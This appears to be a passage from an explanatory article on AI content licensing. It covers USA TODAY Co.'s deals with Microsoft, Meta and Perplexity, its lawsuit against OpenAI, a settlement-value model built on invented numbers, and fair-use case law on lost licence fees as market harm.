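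Some newer schemes are meant to spare publishers from negotiating each contract separately. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is meant to pay publishers when AI products use their work, with Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, as the first buyer. Under Really Simple Licensing, publishers post their payment terms and credit requirements through a shared clearinghouse. USA TODAY Co. has joined both. However, a crawler's operator can ignore the posted terms and not pay, just as it can ignore robots.txt.

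CJR points out that the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit. It also cites the media writer Kari McMahon's argument that publishers who rushed into deals may have made it harder to agree on industry-wide standards.

### Reported prices

None of the prices below comes from a published contract.

| Publisher and AI company | Year | Reported price | Kind of figure |
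|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Press report of what it "could" be worth |
| The New York Times and Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press report |
| News Corp and Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Press report of a maximum |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co and OpenAI | 2026 | About $5 million a year | Trade press estimate |
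| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | 2026 | About $3 million a year | Trade press estimate |

The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the price of the first deal in May 2024 and said that it included credits for using OpenAI's technology. Credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, so the deal may cost it less than $250 million. The Amazon figure comes from CJR and the Meta figure from Tobitt. The two Indian estimates come from the trade publication E4m, which Tobitt cites. Bennett, Coleman publishes the Times of India.

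USA TODAY Co. is asking the court for roughly the reported value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both sides' lawyers will know the News Corp figure. A publisher would need ten years to earn $250 million at the top of the Amazon range, and fifty years at the estimated rate for Bennett, Coleman.

Licence fees look small beside statutory damages. The Times produces about half a million works a year, by its chief executive's count. If Amazon's whole fee is for new works, it is paying $40 to $50 for each, while the minimum statutory award is $750 per work. Damages should be higher than the fee because they are partly meant to deter copying, but a gap of 15 times or more gives a publisher with timely registrations a good reason to think about suing.

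### USA TODAY Co.'s deals and what they earn

Gannett told investors that the Perplexity deal launched fully on October 8, 2025. The company sued OpenAI exactly a year later. On October 30, 2025, it announced the Microsoft licence, timed to support the launch of Microsoft's marketplace. The Meta deal followed in December. In USA TODAY Co.'s *TDAY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Reed described it as a multiyear licence for new and archival articles and the company's largest AI deal so far.

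The company has not disclosed what any of the three pays. It reports the income under "digital other", together with syndication (selling articles to other publishers) and affiliate income (commission on purchases readers make through its links). The figures for late 2025 and the dollar increases for the last two quarters are calculated from the growth rates it reported.

| Quarter | Digital other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase |
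|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | About $27 million | 27.1% | About $6 million |
| January to March 2026 | $33.8 million | 125.6% | $18.8 million |
| April to June 2026 | $20.4 million | 20.2% | $3.4 million |
| July to September 2026 | $21.3 million | 24.8% | $4.2 million |

Reed said that the agreements with Meta and Microsoft had a "notable impact" on the first quarter of 2026. Digital advertising brought in $80.9 million that quarter, more than twice as much as the whole digital other line (PPC Land, 2026). These figures contradict the article's own headline, which claimed that the company made more money from AI than from ads.

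Over the first nine months of 2026, digital other revenue was about $26 million higher than a year earlier. If AI deals account for all of the increase, they added about 1.6 percent to revenue of $1.6 billion. The true figure could be lower if syndication also grew, or higher if it shrank. The deals matter more to profit than to revenue. USA TODAY Co. calls them high-margin, which is plausible because it has already paid to produce the articles. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, was about $167 million over the same period. If AI deals brought in the full $26 million and the company kept nearly all of it, they supplied about 16 percent of adjusted EBITDA.

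The income is also erratic. USA TODAY Co. (2026) warned in April that it expected licensing to be "lumpy", and digital other revenue fell by 40 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026. PPC Land (2026) takes the drop as a sign that the contracts are few and large. Accounting may explain some of it, because a company can often book the fee for an archive when it hands the archive over but has to spread the fee for future articles over the life of the contract.

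The company needed the money by the time it sued. Its third-quarter revenue fell 7.4 percent and it lost $4.6 million (Editor and Publisher, *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*, 2026). It also lowered its forecast for the year, partly because of the timing of expected AI deals (Griffin, *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). Reed still expected to announce one or two more deals before the end of December but acknowledged that they had slowed across the industry.

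Reed would most like a deal with Google. In August he said he hoped to negotiate a fair licence under which the newspapers would appear in both ordinary search results and AI summaries. He said the company would block Google's crawler first if necessary, perhaps within nine to 15 months. A publisher that blocks crawlers can sell access to its pages even if training is fair use, because fair use does not oblige it to let crawlers in.

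### Whether the company negotiated with OpenAI first

No public account shows whether USA TODAY Co. tried to sell OpenAI a licence before suing. PayAuthors' summary of the complaint mentions no talks. The New York Times, by contrast, said in its 2023 complaint that it had spent months negotiating with OpenAI and Microsoft.

There is some indirect evidence that USA TODAY Co. approached OpenAI about a licensing deal. In April 2026 Reed told investors that the company was pursuing deals with "foundational model providers", start-ups and licensing platforms. OpenAI is a foundational model provider, but so are Google and Anthropic, and Reed did not name any companies. USA TODAY Co. had Microsoft and Meta as customers, so it would be odd if it had never approached OpenAI, whose crawlers were making 70 million requests a month. Even if it did, OpenAI may have shown no interest, and the two companies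 may never have negotiated.

Failed talks would not by themselves hurt OpenAI's fair use defence. In the 1994 case about the rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a copier who asks for permission and is refused can still claim fair use. Otherwise, asking would put a copier at a disadvantage. Talks could matter more to damages, because an offer that OpenAI turned down would show how much the publishers wanted to be paid and that OpenAI knew they objected.

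### Suing one company and licensing to another

Like USA TODAY Co., other news publishers license their work to some AI companies and sue others. The Times licenses to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. News Corp licenses to OpenAI and Meta, while two of its businesses, Dow Jones and the New York Post, are suing Perplexity. News Corp is also suing the browser maker Brave, which it accuses of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. CNN signed with Google in 2026 and sued Perplexity. Perplexity is a paying partner of USA TODAY Co., though some of the publisher's competitors have sued it.

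Licensing articles to some companies while suing others is consistent. A copyright owner can choose its customers, and a paying customer may well expect the publisher to pursue those who take the same articles without paying.

The Microsoft licence could complicate the case against OpenAI, since Microsoft has built AI products on OpenAI's models. If the licence lets Microsoft use the newspapers' articles in those products, OpenAI might argue that it covers some of the copying. If the licence also released Microsoft from claims over past training, OpenAI could ask the court to subtract what Microsoft paid for the release from any damages, on the principle that a plaintiff should not collect twice for one injury. Both arguments depend on licence terms that neither company has published.

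The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in Brazil in August 2025 and settled in 2026 by signing a licensing agreement, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google, according to Tobitt, who gives no price. The settlement shows that a publisher can sue OpenAI and still become its partner later, but it is weak evidence of what an American newspaper could get. Brazilian law lists specific exceptions to copyright and has no open-ended fair use defence, so OpenAI faced different legal arguments there. OpenAI also had only one newspaper to satisfy and a smaller risk of setting a price for thousands of others.

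### When a licence is worth more than a lawsuit

A publisher deciding whether to settle can compare the offer with what the lawsuit is worth on average. It multiplies the likely award by the chance of winning, reduces the result because the money would arrive years later, and subtracts the cost of the lawyers:

value of suing = chance of winning × award × discount for delay − legal costs

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a publisher would receive $200 million in four years if it won its lawsuit. If the publisher discounts future money at 10 percent a year, that award is worth about $137 million today. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the claim is worth about $55 million. Subtracting $15 million in legal costs leaves about $40 million, so the publisher should accept any offer above that.

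OpenAI's expected loss is the same $55 million, plus its own legal costs. If those are also $15 million, it should pay up to $70 million to end the case. Any settlement between $40 million and $70 million leaves both sides better off than fighting. Spread over a five-year licence, that is roughly $10 million to $18 million a year.

The range exists only because a deal saves both sides their legal costs, and it disappears if they disagree enough about the law. If the publisher thinks its chance of winning is 60 percent, it will want at least $67 million. If OpenAI thinks the publisher's chance is 20 percent, it will pay no more than $42 million. They would then go to court, even though a deal would have saved them a combined $30 million. Before a court has ruled on fair use for news, two competent legal teams could easily disagree this much.

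A ruling in the older newspaper cases would bring their estimates closer together and move the range. Every other invented number stays the same in the next table.

| Ruling on fair use | Publisher's chance of winning | Least the publisher should accept | Most OpenAI should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | $40 million | $70 million |
| For OpenAI | 10% | −$1 million | $29 million |
| Against OpenAI | 80% | $94 million | $124 million |

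After a ruling for OpenAI, the publisher would lose money on average by continuing the lawsuit, so it could not credibly threaten to go to trial. OpenAI might then pay nothing for past use of the publisher's articles, although it could still want to buy access to new ones. After a ruling against OpenAI, the smallest settlement the publisher should accept would more than double. An appeal would weaken both effects because neither side could be sure the ruling would stand.

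Stein could also rule that training is fair use but retrieval is not. Publishers would then have little to charge for in their archives but could charge more for current news, and licences would look more like the Post's announced deal with OpenAI than the Times's deal with Amazon.

The example leaves out several factors that matter to the real companies. OpenAI faces many publishers, so it might refuse a price that makes sense for USA TODAY Co. alone if Richner's group and others would demand the same. A licence also gives OpenAI future articles, so it should pay more for one than for a release from legal claims alone. A publisher in debt may prefer a smaller, certain sum to the uncertain outcome of a lawsuit. At the end of September 2026, USA TODAY Co. had $68.2 million in cash and $952.9 million of debt, according to Griffin.

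The same reasoning may explain some of the slowdown that Reed described. With a ruling possible in 2027, an AI company or publisher that expects to win has little reason to agree to 2026 prices. AI companies may also have already licensed most of the news they want.

### Lost licence fees as market harm

These deals could also affect whether OpenAI's unlicensed copying counts as fair use. Courts generally treat the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, as the most important, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. The publishers have little evidence that training reduced their readership. They have better evidence that AI companies pay for articles, so they can argue that OpenAI harmed them by not paying.

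The leading case is the Second Circuit's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company Texaco because its researchers photocopied articles for their own files. As a test, the parties used eight articles that one researcher, Donald Chickering, had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. The evidence about lost subscriptions did not strongly favour either side. But the Copyright Clearance Center already sold photocopying licences on behalf of publishers, and the court counted the fees Texaco had not paid as market harm and ruled against the company. Texaco later settled for more than $1 million and took out a licence.

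USA TODAY Co. can argue that it is in the same position. Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity pay for its journalism, and OpenAI pays News Corp for similar journalism but used USA TODAY Co.'s without paying.

The objection is that this argument is circular. A publisher has lost a fee only if the copier needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. Any copier could have offered to pay something, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, the copyright owner would always win the fourth factor. Judge Dennis Jacobs made this point in his dissent in *Texaco*, 32 years before he dissented in Raw Story's appeal. He observed that the market for photocopying licences would not develop fully unless courts rejected fair use, yet the majority was rejecting fair use partly because of that market.

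The *Texaco* majority answered by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, which excludes licences that nobody would ever sell. It also said that a convenient way to pay makes unlicensed copying less fair but doesn't settle the case by itself. That second point has some merit, because one reason to excuse copying is that getting permission would be impractical, and that reason weakens when a company can buy a licence as easily as a subscription.

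The rule is awkward when applied to AI, though, because each licence that OpenAI signs, even if only to avoid a lawsuit, becomes evidence that a market exists. A developer that refused to pay anyone would add no such evidence.

The Second Circuit later limited *Texaco*. In 2006 it ruled on a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced seven of the band's concert posters and tickets at reduced size, after the publisher and the copyright owner had failed to agree on a fee. The court held that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, because owners could otherwise prevent fair use by offering to sell licences. But in 2018 the court counted lost fees against TVEyes, the television search service, even though it thought the service somewhat transformative. TVEyes's clients paid to watch the broadcasts, which showed that the broadcaster could have charged for that use itself.

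The American rulings of 2025 conflict less over lost licence fees than they appear to, because all three results are consistent with the Second Circuit's rule in the Grateful Dead case. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found training transformative. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop but said that copyright law did not entitle authors to exploit it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria also found training transformative, and he excluded lost fees to avoid circular reasoning. The trial judge in *ROSS* counted lost fees only after finding that ROSS's use was not transformative.

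Chhabria did not think that having to pay would stop AI development. He wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary for training as the companies say, the companies will find a way to compensate the owners. The Copyright Office took a position closer to *Texaco* in its May 2025 report. It said that unlicensed training should count against a developer if licences that meet the developer's needs are available, but that there is no working market to harm if the barriers to licensing cannot be overcome.

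Lost licence fees will probably help the publishers on pretraining only if they have already persuaded Stein that it has little or no transformative purpose, in which case the first factor would favour them anyway. The argument is stronger for retrieval, because AI companies clearly pay to show news in their answers and the TVEyes decision is a closer precedent.

When OpenAI assembled WebText, hardly anyone was selling newspaper articles for training language models. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive in July 2023, in one of the first such deals. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the publishers therefore have to argue that a market was likely to develop, while USA TODAY Co. can point to three customers of its own in the case of GPT-5.6.

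OpenAI can answer that it pays for other things in its licences, such as reliable feeds, the right to display quotations and freedom from lawsuits, and that the deals therefore don't show a market for training. The Post's announcement fits that account, but the Associated Press and Amazon deals do not. Meta's licence is harder to classify, because Meta could use archival articles either to train models or to answer questions about the past. OpenAI will presumably request USA TODAY Co.'s contracts in discovery. If the contracts set a single fee for training and retrieval, experts will have to divide it to estimate what OpenAI would have paid for training alone.
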